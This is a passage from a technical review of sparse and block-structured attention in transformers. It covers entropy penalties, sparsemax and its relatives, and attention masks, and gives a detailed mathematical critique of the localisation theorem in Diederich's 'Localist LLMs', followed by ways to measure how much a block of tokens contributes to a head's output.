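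Distance can also be built into attention itself. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) treats attention as the solution of an optimisation problem. Adding a linear distance cost to that problem amounts to subtracting the cost from the scores, as the existing method ALiBi does. Subtracting 2 from the scores of "The" and "tea" would lower the weight on "tea" from 58 to 36 per cent. The subtraction applies every time the model runs, whereas a training penalty acts only through the learned parameters and is not enforced on new text.

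### Entropy penalties

Another option is to add the attention entropy to the loss, so that training lowers it. For one query the entropy is H = −Σ_j a_j log2 a_j, and the same derivation as before gives its gradient on a score:

∂H/∂s_j = −a_j(log2 a_j + H).

Gradient descent therefore raises the score of every token whose weight is above 2^(−H) and lowers the rest. In the example, H is 1.60 bits, so the cut-off is 0.33. Only "tea", at 0.58, is above it, so its score rises and the other three fall. The penalty strengthens whichever token already has the most weight, whether or not that token helps the prediction.

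The entropy of the block masses, −Σ_g M_g log2 M_g, is a better penalty for concentrating attention on blocks. It is zero when all attention is on one block, however that attention is distributed within the block. The table compares the penalties for a query at the last of eight tokens, with two blocks of four and a distance of 1 between them.

| Attention pattern | Group lasso | Cross-block mass | Token entropy (bits) | Block entropy (bits) |
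|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all eight tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Even over the other block | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Even over its own block | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One token in the other block | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only block entropy is zero for every pattern that stays within one block and positive for the pattern that spans both. It doesn't favor either block, so the prediction loss determines which one the head attends to, or chance does if both give the same loss. A head can attend only to nearby parts of an image and still spread its attention over many of them, so *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) measures both distance and entropy.

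In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty on token entropy in text classifiers. They used recurrent networks with a single attention layer because preliminary tests on transformers like BERT gave them little hope of finding one layer or head with plausible attention. They compared the attention with words that people had highlighted as reasons for the correct answer in hate speech, restaurant reviews and pairs of sentences. A weak penalty brought the attention closer to the highlights on all three datasets with little loss of accuracy.

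A stronger penalty made attention collapse. One pair in the dataset matches a description of two children lying on a rug with some wooden bricks with the sentence "Two children are on a rug." At a penalty weight of 0.06, attention fell on a single word in each sentence, "with" in the first and "rug" in the second. The gradient would lead one to expect this, since the penalty rewards concentrating attention on "with" as much as on "rug". Across the whole sentence-pair dataset, the F-score, a measure of accuracy, dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793. Nguyen and colleagues measured only plausibility, so the gains from the weak penalty don't show that the models relied more on the highlighted words.

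Forcing attention to concentrate may also fail to bring the benefits of concentration that a model learns on its own. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained small transformers first on abstract symbol manipulation, such as tracking the contents of a stack, and then on a retrieval task, in which the model receives 30 marker-value pairs and must return the value for a given marker. After both stages, five of the model's eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8 on the paper's scale, and the other three about 3.0. Transferring only the three sharpest heads from the first stage preserved its full benefit, whereas transferring the three most diffuse heads was no better than training from scratch.

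The experimenters then used an entropy penalty to push the entropy of three heads to 0.8 in a model that had not gone through the first stage. Over ten runs with different random seeds, this model did much worse than the one with the transferred heads. Its heads were just as sharp but presumably attended to different targets. The experimenters concluded that low entropy was a side effect of what the model had learned in the first stage, not the cause of its success.

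Results from image models look more favourable. In *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025), a vision transformer trained with an entropy penalty kept a quarter of its attention, and the regions it kept overlapped with the outlines of objects at 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. With an L1 (lasso) penalty, the overlap was 0.41 at the same sparsity. This comparison depends on where the L1 penalty was applied, because it would have been constant on normalised attention weights. The outlines also came from another model, and agreement with them is evidence that the attention looks sensible but does not show that the classification depended on it.

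An entropy term can be used for purposes other than minimising entropy. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) adds one with a weight of only 0.00001 to keep attention balanced, so that heads specialise. Comparisons of "entropy-regularised" models therefore need to account for whether each model's term raises or lowers entropy.

### Replacing softmax

Softmax itself contains a reward for spreading attention. As Litman proves, the softmax weights are the unique solution to the problem of choosing weights p_j, non-negative and summing to 1, that maximise

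Σ_j p_j × score_j + temperature × H(p),

with the entropy H in natural logarithms. The first term alone would put everything on the token with the highest score. The entropy term pulls the weights apart, and its slope becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so it always pays to give a token at least a little. Exact zeros require a different second term.

Martins and Astudillo proposed sparsemax, which replaces the entropy with −½ Σ_j p_j². This is the same as finding the list of valid weights closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. The solution subtracts one threshold from all scores and sets negative results to zero:

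p_j = max(0, s_j − threshold),

where the threshold is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. For "The tea is cold", the scores after division by 2 are 0, 2, 0.5 and 1. The threshold is 1, so "tea" gets 2 − 1 = 1 and every other token gets zero. At a temperature of 4 the scores halve, the threshold is 0.25, and "tea" and "cold" get 0.75 and 0.25.

Entmax covers the range between softmax and sparsemax. Its second term is

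Σ_j (p_j − p_j^α) / (α(α − 1)),

where α is at least 1. As α approaches 1 this becomes the entropy and gives softmax, and at 2 it gives sparsemax. For any α above 1, weights can be exactly zero.

| Function | The | tea | is | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Entmax (α = 1.5) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These functions add no penalty to the training loss. The zeros come from the formula and appear on every text, including texts not seen in training. A drawback is that a token with zero weight receives no gradient through that query. If a sparsemax head wrongly gives "is" zero weight in one sentence, training on that sentence can't directly correct the error. The correction has to come from texts where similar tokens still have some weight.

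Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used entmax in a transformer and learned a separate α between 1 and 2 for each attention head. Their translation models had six layers and eight heads for each of three kinds of attention, so learning one α per head added only 144 parameters. Translation quality did not suffer. On English–German, the largest of four datasets, the BLEU score was 26.02 with softmax, 25.89 with α fixed at 1.5 and 26.93 with learned α. Training ran at about 75 per cent of the softmax model's speed.

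Most of the tracked heads became denser at first, and some turned sparse after about a thousand steps. One head's α dropped to about 1.3 before ending near 2, which made it one of the sparsest. In the encoder, the heads split into a very sparse group and a fairly dense one, so learning the level of sparsity during training does not make all attention sparse.

One sparse head, with an α of 1.91, formed blocks without any block penalty. It mostly attended to its own token, but when a word was split into several tokens, it shared its attention among two or three of them. Correia and colleagues scored each head by how much attention it kept within the tokens of a split word. No softmax head scored above 80 per cent, while the two best heads with learned α scored 88.5 and 89.8. Another head, which linked question words to the question mark, learned an α of only 1.05 but still put 99.5 per cent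 of its attention on the mark. The matching softmax head put 98.5 per cent there, so a head can concentrate its attention without exact zeros. Correia and colleagues present these results as an analysis of how heads behave, not as explanations of particular translations.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat the words with nonzero attention weight as the explanation of a classifier's output, much as a statistician explains a lasso model by the variables it keeps. Checking whether the output depended on those words requires the faithfulness tests described later.

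### Fusedmax and oscarmax

Sparsemax selects single tokens, which may be scattered across the text. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, extended it to groups. Their fusedmax maximises

Σ_j p_j s_j − ½ Σ_j p_j² − λ Σ_j |p_j+1 − p_j|.

The last term penalizes every difference between neighbouring weights. Because it penalizes the absolute difference, it can make neighbours exactly equal, just as the lasso can make parameters exactly zero.

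The computation first smooths the scores, pulling neighbouring scores together until some merge into segments with a common value. It then applies sparsemax to the smoothed scores. Since all tokens in a segment have the same smoothed score, sparsemax gives them all the same weight, which can be zero. As λ rises, the weights in the running example change as follows.

| λ | Smoothed scores | The | tea | is | cold |
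|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 1.2, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 for all | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At 0.4, "is" and "cold" form a segment, and at 0.5 "tea" joins them. At 0.875 the whole sentence is one segment and attention is uniform. Fusedmax finds block boundaries from the scores, whereas the group lasso needs them in advance. But the formula makes the weights within a segment equal. The word "is" has a lower score than "cold" and contributes nothing to the output, yet at 0.4 it gets the same weight because of its position in the sentence. A reader who sees "is cold" highlighted therefore can't infer that the head used both words.

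Oscarmax can also group tokens that are not neighbours. It replaces the last term of fusedmax with λ times the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of the larger weight in the pair. This merges weights of similar size regardless of position. With scores of 2, 0, 1.8 and 0.6, sparsemax gives 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 0, while oscarmax at λ = 0.2 gives 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. Fusedmax at the same λ gives the first and third tokens different weights, 0.7 and 0.3, because a low-scoring token separates them. For images, *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) extends fusedmax to two dimensions, so that attention selects connected regions.

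Niculae and Blondel tested their functions on three tasks, using λ = 0.1 for fusedmax and 0.01 for oscarmax. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 82.41 per cent with fusedmax, 82.39 with sparsemax, 81.76 with oscarmax and 81.66 with softmax. In translation, every function scored within one BLEU point of the best on all ten language pairs. In sentence summarization, fusedmax beat softmax on every measure. Structured attention therefore did not reduce accuracy, but fusedmax was often only slightly better than plain sparsemax.

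Niculae and Blondel's evidence for better interpretability consists of example plots. In one, the text describes a concert where a band is playing and the attendants are dancing, and the model has to judge the statement "No one is dancing." All four versions of the model correctly answered that the text contradicts the statement. They single out fusedmax for identifying the meaningful segment "band is playing", but a person asked for the contradiction would point to the dancing attendants. A method that selects readable phrases can therefore look more interpretable without identifying the evidence that matters.

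### Masks and other methods

A mask enforces sparsity more directly than a penalty, by deleting low scores before softmax. Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Crisp Attention*, used one while training DistilBERT, a small language model with six layers of 12 heads, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For 80 per cent sparsity, they set the lowest 80 per cent of a head's scores to minus infinity, and softmax divided the attention among the rest. They call this structured sparsity, but the mask removes individual scores, not groups, and the training loss contains no penalty.

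| Model | Share of scores masked | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0% | 90.62% |
| Share varies by layer | 60% on average | 91.35% |
| Same share in every layer | 80% | 91.23% |
| Share varies by layer | 80% on average | 91.59% |

Gandhi and Gandhi conclude that sparsity prevents overfitting and so improves accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. The validation set has 872 sentences, so the largest gain amounts to eight or nine sentences, and the reported correlation of 0.949 between sparsity and accuracy is based on four models. The masked models also had lower attention entropy, as expected when most of the scores are removed. They did not test whether the remaining weights explained the predictions better. The result does suggest that a model can do without most of its attention on this task.

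Recent penalties on groups of attention weights are rarer than the term "group sparsity on attention" suggests. Dhurandhar and colleagues use "attention sparsification" for a penalty on rows of projection weights. *Neural Attention Search* (2025) comes closer to penalising attention itself. It sorts tokens into types that determine how long later tokens can attend to them, and penalises each token according to how many positions can attend to it. For a token at position i that stays visible to the end of a text of length L, the penalty is λ(L − i)/L. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this is 0.9λ for the 100th token and 0.1λ for the 900th. In effect, the group is a column of the attention table. The penalty avoids the group lasso's problem because the number of visible positions can change, whereas the sum of a query's attention weights is fixed.

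L0 penalties are also based on counting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists them as the way to train for sparse attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies this idea to gates on edges, which a later section covers.

Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, concentrate attention on image regions without penalising the weights. During training, they pick a random box in an image, keep only the heads that attend most to it, and train the output to match what a second copy of the model produces from the cropped box alone. Another loss does the same for everything outside the box. With both losses, different heads came to attend to different parts of the image. As with the entropy penalty on images, the test was agreement with object outlines. When they used the average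 attention to separate objects from background, the overlap with the true outlines rose from 63.7 to 67.3 per cent on one dataset and from 58.1 to 60.7 on another. Either loss alone made little difference, and classification became slightly worse.

Attention can become group-sparse without a sparsity penalty. *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) analyses a transformer with one attention layer on data where only one group of variables determines the label. It proves that ordinary training puts almost all attention on that group. The proof assumes unlimited training data and a single relevant group, which is far from language. But in this case the model attends to the right group because doing so lowers the prediction loss, which none of the penalties above can guarantee.

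## The claim that a strong enough penalty localises attention

Diederich (2025) claims in *Localist LLMs* that once a group lasso penalty on W_Q and W_K passes a certain threshold, attention must concentrate on the relevant block. The proof contains a correct statement about softmax, but it concerns heads whose scores already favour the right block, and the penalty tends to reduce that advantage.

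### The objective and the theorem

Diederich wants a model that can switch between two regimes. In one, attention follows written rules, so that a regulator in medicine or finance can check which rule a decision used. In the other, the model works like an ordinary transformer and generalises better. The method divides the input into blocks that correspond to categories such as entities, relations or time expressions, and training minimises

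task loss + Σ_h Σ_i λ_i (‖W_Q,i‖ + ‖W_K,i‖) + β‖W_V‖²,

where h runs over the heads, i over the blocks, and W_Q,i is the part of W_Q that belongs to block i. The penalty strengths λ_i can differ between heads, and together they form what Diederich calls the locality dial. The squared penalty on W_V shrinks the values without removing any.

Each block has anchors, which are tokens that represent the block and attract attention to it. *Rule Encoding and Compliance in Large Language Models* (Diederich, 2025) describes them as recurring markers, such as "if" and "then" in a rule a developer writes into a model's instructions. Because these markers always look the same, their keys should be distinct from other keys.

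The theorem assumes a positive margin δ, the amount by which scores for keys in the right block exceed all other scores. With τ for the temperature, it requires every λ_i to be at least

(C′/τ) e^(−δ/τ),

where C′ combines several constants, including the block's size and a limit on how strongly the loss responds to attention. Then, at any global minimiser (any setting of the parameters with the lowest possible objective), each column of a head's W_Q and W_K is zero outside a single block. The theorem adds that attention concentrates on that block and that the share going elsewhere is exponentially small.

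The proof has six steps.

1. A group of weights can stay at zero only if the gradient of the task loss with respect to it has a norm of at most λ_i.
2. This gradient passes through softmax, which multiplies each key's contribution by its attention weight and divides by the temperature.
3. The gradient for a wrong block is therefore at most a constant times the attention that the block receives.
4. Because of the margin, a wrong block receives at most e^(−δ/τ) of the attention.
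5. The gradient is then at most (C′/τ) e^(−δ/τ). A penalty of this size satisfies the condition in step 1, so the wrong block's weights are zero.
6. What remains is a problem within one block. At low temperatures it resembles assigning each query to one key, and Diederich argues that it has essentially one solution.

By the end of step 4, the margin and softmax alone have moved attention off the wrong blocks. The penalty then removes weights that hardly affect the loss.

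The theorem's penalty threshold is lowest when the scores already concentrate attention. For "localist mode", Diederich recommends a penalty of at least 10, a margin of 2 and a temperature of 0.1. The ratio δ/τ is then 20, and the threshold is 0.00000002 × C′, which almost any penalty would exceed unless C′ is enormous. For "distributed mode", with a margin of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the threshold is 0.9 × C′, about 44 million times higher.

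A low threshold does not imply concentrated attention. With a margin of 2, the threshold falls from 0.18 × C′ at a temperature of 2 to 0.01 × C′ at a temperature of 100, where attention is almost uniform. The formula measures how strongly the task loss counteracts the penalty, and this effect is weak both when attention is very sharp and when the temperature is so high that the scores barely affect attention.

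### How much attention leaks

How much attention stays in the right block depends on the margin, the temperature and the number of keys. Suppose that a query sees N keys, of which m are in the right block. Each right key has a score of at least s + δ, and every other key has a score of at most s. After division by the temperature, the exponentials of the right keys add up to at least m e^((s+δ)/τ), and those of the others to at most (N − m) e^(s/τ). The share of attention outside the right block, the leakage, is the second sum divided by the total of both. Cancelling the common factor gives

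leakage ≤ (N − m) e^(−δ/τ) / (m + (N − m) e^(−δ/τ)).

This bound is exact when scores are equal among the right keys and equal among the wrong keys. Diederich's paper on rule encoding already has the same formula in another form, in which the share of attention on m equally good anchors is m e^s / (m e^s + n − m), where n is the number of keys and s is the anchors' advantage.

*Localist LLMs* omits these counts. If every key in the right block has the margin, e^(−δ/τ) is a valid bound on the attention to a single wrong block no larger than the right one. But Diederich then uses the same expression, up to an unspecified constant, for all attention outside the right block. That total can be large even if each wrong key gets little attention, because there may be very many wrong keys.

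A sequel brings N back. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, derives the bound

(N − m) e^(−δ/τ) / (1 + (N − m) e^(−δ/τ)),

which is cautious because it counts only one right key. The table compares the three formulas for 64 keys, five of them in the right block.

| δ/τ | Correct bound | Formula without N | Sequel's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 61% | 14% | 89% |
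| 5 | 7.4% | 0.7% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.000002% | 0.0000002% | 0.00001% |

At the localist mode's ratio of 20, the differences between the formulas don't matter, because almost no attention leaks out of the right block under any of them. At a ratio of 2, the formula without N implies that the head attends mostly to the right block, but most of its attention may be elsewhere.

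The sequel then drops N from the bound again, stating that the leakage is at most e^(−δ/τ) if e^(δ/τ) is at least 2(N − m). When δ/τ is 5, the condition holds, since e⁵ is about 148 and 2 × 59 is 118. But five right keys with exactly that margin can leak 7.4 per cent, eleven times the stated bound. The sequel's penalty threshold relies on this bound, so it also omits N.

Longer texts allow more leakage because they contain more keys. With a ratio of 5 and five right keys, leakage can reach 7.4 per cent among 64 keys and 92 per cent among 8,192. Keeping it to 1 per cent requires a ratio of about 7.1 in the short text and 12 in the long one. The required ratio grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

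Other work on softmax finds the same dependence. According to *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a study of why attention sharpens too early in training, one key among 64 can receive 99 per cent of the attention only if the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 8.7 after division by the temperature. *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a new attention architecture, proves that a lead of just over 8.7 for the top key is enough. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores have fixed upper and lower limits, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to 1/N as the text grows, so no margin within those limits can keep attention concentrated. In localist mode, a ratio of 20 would limit leakage to 0.04 per cent even among a million keys, but that ratio is difficult to achieve.

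### An average margin is not enough

*Localist LLMs* defines the margin as an average over queries, but step 4 uses it as if every query had that margin. Suppose half the queries have a margin of 4 and the other half have a margin of 0. The average is 2, as in localist mode. At a temperature of 0.1, the first half leak almost nothing. The others spread their attention evenly over all 64 keys, so 92 per cent of it falls outside the correct block. Average leakage is therefore 46 per cent, although the formula predicts almost zero.

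In the sequel, Diederich assumes instead that all but a small fraction of queries have the margin. That is a better assumption, but the sequel's bound should account for the exceptions and does not. If 5 per cent of queries have no margin, they may send all their attention outside the right block and add up to 5 percentage points to the average leakage. The sequel also defines the margin only against the anchors of other blocks, but applies it to every token outside the right block. A token that is not an anchor could have the highest score of all.

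Both papers also derive a lower bound on pointer fidelity, the attention on positions that a rule designates in advance. The proof relies on the claim that attention outside the designated positions can't exceed attention outside the right block, because those positions lie within the block. The inequality should go the other way, because attention can also fall on the rest of the block. If a rule designates one token in a block of five and all five have the same score, that token gets at most 20 per cent of the attention, however large the margin. The bound holds only when the rule designates the whole block.

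Averaging in step 3 causes another problem. The right block can change from one query to the next, but the theorem assigns a single block to each column of a head's weights. If a head needs dates for half of its queries and names for the other half, each block receives about half of the attention over the training data, so neither block's gradient has to be small. The argument works only for a head that needs the same block for every query.

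### A strong penalty limits the margin

Step 1 gives a necessary condition for a group to be zero. The proof shows that the condition holds and concludes that the group must be zero at every global minimiser, which does not follow. For linear regression, *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) derives a necessary and sufficient condition, and Bach and colleagues prove a general version for convex losses. A transformer's loss is not convex, and a head can get stuck with both matrices at zero even when the model would do better by using it.

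This step can be repaired. At a stationary point, the task gradient for a nonzero group must cancel the penalty's gradient, so its norm is exactly λ_i. If the task gradient for a wrong block were always smaller than λ_i when the margin holds, that block's weights would be zero at every stationary point with that margin. But the margin depends on W_Q and W_K, which change during training. The repaired theorem would therefore cover only solutions that already have the margin, and a strong penalty can rule these out.

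To see how, suppose that a head has the same penalty λ on every block, and that setting its W_Q and W_K to zero would raise the task loss by G. At a global minimiser this change can't lower the total objective, so the penalty it saves is at most G:

λ(‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖) ≤ G.

If no input vector is longer than R, no score can exceed R²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ in size, and two scores can differ by at most twice that. For a given sum, the product of the norms is largest when they are equal, at G/(2λ) each. Therefore

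margin ≤ 2R² × (G/(2λ))² = R²G²/(2λ²).

For the same G, doubling the penalty cuts this ceiling to a quarter. With localist mode's penalty of 10 and input vectors of length 16, which is typical of 256 numbers of about size 1, a margin of 2 requires G to be at least 1.25. Flattening this one head would then multiply the model's perplexity by at least about 3.5. In a model with many heads, few are likely to matter that much. The others cannot have a margin of 2 at a global minimiser with this penalty.

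The sequel requires the penalty only on the wrong blocks, so the right block can be left unpenalised and its weights can grow without that ceiling. But someone then has to decide before training which block each head should use, so the penalty can't be used to find the right block.

### Features or token positions

The objective also depends on which part of W_Q belongs to each block, and Diederich's papers define this differently. In *Localist LLMs*, the blocks divide the input space, which suggests groups of input features. In the sequel, the blocks are sets of token positions, and W_Q,i consists of the columns for those positions. *AILA* (Diederich, 2025), the first paper with experiments on these models, uses the rows instead.

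In an ordinary transformer, the rows of W_Q correspond to input features and the columns to channels, not to token positions. The model in *AILA* has 256 input features but reads 64 tokens at a time, so the rows can't match the positions one to one. Setting the first five rows to zero would remove five features from the query of every token, not just the first five tokens.

Rows and positions do coincide under a special encoding. If the input vector of token 3 has a 1 in the third place and zeros everywhere else, then row 3 of W_Q is the query of token 3. But such a vector contains only the token's position, not the word. To include the word, the encoding could give each block of tokens its own set of features, and each token's vector would have zeros in the sets of all other blocks. With 64 tokens in blocks of five and 256 features per set, this would take 13 sets, so each vector would have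 3,328 numbers. Later layers would also have to keep the sets separate while attention mixes information between positions.

Even with this encoding, the argument in step 3 works for W_K but not for W_Q. A wrong block's part of W_K produces the keys of that block's tokens, and these affect the loss only in proportion to the attention they receive. Its part of W_Q produces the queries of those tokens. A query's gradient depends on every key it attends to, and can be large if the query divides its attention between two different keys, whichever blocks those keys are in.

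If those parts of W_Q did reach zero, tokens in the other blocks would have queries of zero. Their attention scores would all be zero, making their attention uniform, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion. In a text of 64 tokens without a causal mask, each of the 59 tokens outside the one surviving five-token block would give that block 5/64 of its attention, or about 8 per cent.

Diederich describes a different outcome in *AILA*, where W_Q and W_K have a separate part for every block and queries can attend only to keys in their own block. But a score of zero between two blocks does not prevent attention between them. If a query's five correct keys each score 2 after division by the temperature, and 59 keys outside its block score zero, 61 per cent of its attention still goes outside the block.

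### Recruiting new blocks

*Localist LLMs* requires someone to specify all blocks before training. The sequel's main purpose is to remove this requirement by letting the model add blocks as needed. The program looks for queries whose attention entropy is higher than their block's anchors should allow and clusters them by what they attend to. It adds a cluster as a new block if the expected fall in entropy exceeds the cost of the block's anchors by a fixed threshold.

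Diederich proves that this process must stop, because each new block lowers an objective by at least the threshold and the objective cannot fall below zero. If the objective starts at no more than ln 64, or about 4.16, and the threshold is 0.5, at most nine blocks can be added. The proof holds as long as nothing raises the objective between additions, but further training might raise it. Diederich's measure also adds a penalty for high entropy, so its starting value can exceed ln N.

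Recruitment does not solve the problem of the margin. A new block attracts concentrated attention only if it has its own margin, which the recruitment theorem assumes. Adding a block can also lower the margins of old blocks, although Diederich states that it leaves them unchanged. The paper defines the margin by comparing the right anchors with the best competitor among all other blocks' anchors, which include any new ones. If an old block leads by 2 and a new anchor scores only 0.5 below the old block's weakest anchor, the margin falls to 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio δ/τ drops from 20 to 5.

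In *Progressive Localisation*, Diederich drops the penalty on W_Q and W_K and penalises attention between blocks directly. The theorem does not apply to this objective, but a simpler argument gives a real guarantee. Let P be the cross-block penalty before multiplication by its strength λ. Suppose that some model could keep its attention within blocks, or come as close to this as one likes, with a task loss only G above the lowest possible. The best model overall cannot have a worse total, so

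P ≤ G/λ.

If G is 0.5 and λ is 10, P is at most 0.05. A strong enough penalty on the attention weights therefore localises attention at the global minimum, at least on the training data. But the block it localises attention to is always the token's own, and ordinary training may not find the global minimum.

### Where a margin could come from

Diederich presents the margin as an assumption and treats it as something engineers have to create. *Localist LLMs* suggests choosing anchors that are typical of their block and making the anchors of different blocks as dissimilar as possible. A separate program would check the model's outputs against the rules and strengthen the margin whenever it found a violation. On this reading, the theorem is a design guide for engineers, who would aim for a high ratio of margin to temperature and use the corrected leakage bound to calculate the ratio they need.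 Diederich lists tests of the threshold formula on real data as future work.

Repeating anchors helps up to a point. At a ratio of 2, raising the number of right keys from five to ten among 64 reduces the maximum leakage from 61 to 42 per cent. But attention spread evenly over the right keys then has an entropy of 3.3 bits instead of 2.3, so it becomes harder to tell which of them the head used. Diederich's paper on rule encoding describes this trade-off correctly, and adds that repeated anchors take up space in the text that other rules may need.

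Lowering the temperature raises the ratio without changing any weights. In *AILA*, Diederich proposes training at a moderate temperature and lowering it when someone needs to inspect the model. This sharpens attention on whichever keys already score highest. If a wrong block's score leads by 2, a temperature of 0.1 concentrates practically all attention on it.

The temperature is also the only part of the locality dial that has an effect when changed after training, because the penalties exist only in the training objective. *Localist LLMs* presents the whole dial as adjustable without retraining, but Diederich acknowledges in *Progressive Localisation* that the models tested there had to be trained separately for each setting.

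Training at a very low temperature can make training unstable or leave the model less accurate. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* reports an experiment in which an image model's temperature was cut to a tenth of its value partway through training. After a cut at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training became unstable. After a cut at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than one without the cut.

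A margin can also arise from the prediction task. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) gave models a series of random vectors, the last of which was correlated with one earlier vector at a hidden position. The models had to find that match and use the vector after it to make a prediction. Only the correlation identified the match, so they had to compare earlier vectors with the last one, the query. In a simplified attention model, the weights grew throughout training while their direction approached the one with the largest margin, and attention concentrated increasingly on the match.

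Gonon and colleagues prove this for runs in which the training loss goes to zero, under several technical conditions. In those runs the weights grow logarithmically without limit. A group lasso on the same weights would stop that growth once a larger margin raised the penalty at least as much as it lowered the prediction loss.

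## What concentration on a block shows

Attention can concentrate on one block because a penalty encouraged it or because doing so improved the model's predictions. In either case, high attention on the block shows only that a head gave most of its weight to the tokens there. Whether the block's text affected the model's answer also depends on the value vectors that the weights multiply and on information that reaches the output by other routes.

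### Block mass, entropy and the effective number of tokens

Block mass is a query's total attention on one block. It means little without its chance level, the mass the block would get if the query spread its attention evenly. A block of five tokens among 50 gets 10 per cent by chance, so a mass of 30 per cent is three times chance. With a causal mask, the chance level changes from query to query. The tenth token can attend to only ten tokens, so a five-token block among them gets 50 per cent by chance, and a mass of 30 per cent is below chance.

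This matters most for averages. In a 50-token text divided into blocks of five, the queries of a causal head with even attention place on average 23 per cent of their attention in their own block, compared with 10 per cent if there were no causal mask, mainly because the first five tokens can attend only to their own block.

The maximum entropy, log2 N bits for a query that sees N tokens, also rises along the text, reaching 5.64 bits when 50 tokens are visible. Attention spread evenly over the visible tokens has an average entropy of only 4.28 bits across all 50 queries, so comparing that average with 5.64 would wrongly suggest concentration. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of attention in models trained to reason, corrects for this by dividing each query's entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens it can see. An entropy of 2.32 bits is 41 per cent of the maximum with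 50 visible tokens and 70 per cent with ten. The study averages the heads of a layer before it computes entropy, which can hide concentration. Two heads that each attend to a single token have an entropy of 0 bits, but if the tokens differ, their average has an entropy of 1 bit.

The effective number of tokens, 2 to the power of the entropy, is easier to picture than the entropy itself. It is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the attention evenly. In "The tea is cold", the entropy of 1.60 bits corresponds to 3.0 tokens out of four. *AdaRoPE* (2026), a paper on how attention heads should adapt to text length, uses a family of such counts, which differ in how much small weights matter. If one token has 90 per cent of the attention and 49 others share the rest evenly, the entropy-based count is 2.0 tokens. Another count in the family, 1 divided by the sum of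 the squared weights, is 1.2.

The table shows five patterns for a query that sees 50 tokens in ten blocks of five.

| Attention pattern | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Mass on block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the five tokens of block 3 | 2.32 | 5 | 100% |
| Even over one token in each of blocks 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 5 | 20% |
| Even over the five tokens of block 7 | 2.32 | 5 | 0% |
| All on one token of block 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
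| Even over all 50 tokens | 5.64 | 50 | 10% |

Entropy depends on the sizes of the attention weights but not on which tokens receive them, so a head that attends to one block can have the same entropy as a head that attends to single words in five blocks. Block mass is the total weight on a block and doesn't show how that weight is distributed within it. A paper that reports only one of these measures therefore doesn't show which of these patterns its model learned.

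### Values of different sizes

A block can receive 90 per cent of the attention and contribute less than a fifth as much to a head's output as a token that receives 10 per cent, because the head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value of norm 0.1 contributes a vector of norm 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of norm 5 contributes one of norm 0.5.

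*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these norms in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, after applying W_V and W_O to each vector. In the head where the norms varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The marker that separates paragraphs received a lot of attention, but its vectors were small, and they tended to be smaller where its attention weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). Common words also had smaller vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights hardly depended on frequency. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words in a way that attention weights don't show.

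Norms alone can also mislead, because vectors can cancel. Suppose a block's two tokens have value vectors (4, 0) and (−4, 0), each with an attention weight of 0.45, and a token outside the block has value vector (0, 5) with a weight of 0.1. The output is (0, 0.5). The block receives 90 per cent of the attention and its value vectors are large, but its net contribution is zero.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction as well. With o for the output and v_j for the value of token j after W_O, they define

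contribution of token j = a_j × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v_j),

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to 1, and a token that works against the output has a negative one. In "The tea is cold", where the output was (5.8, 2.1), "tea" has 58 per cent of the attention but 88 per cent of the contribution. The block "is cold" has 34 per cent of the attention and only 12 per cent of the contribution.

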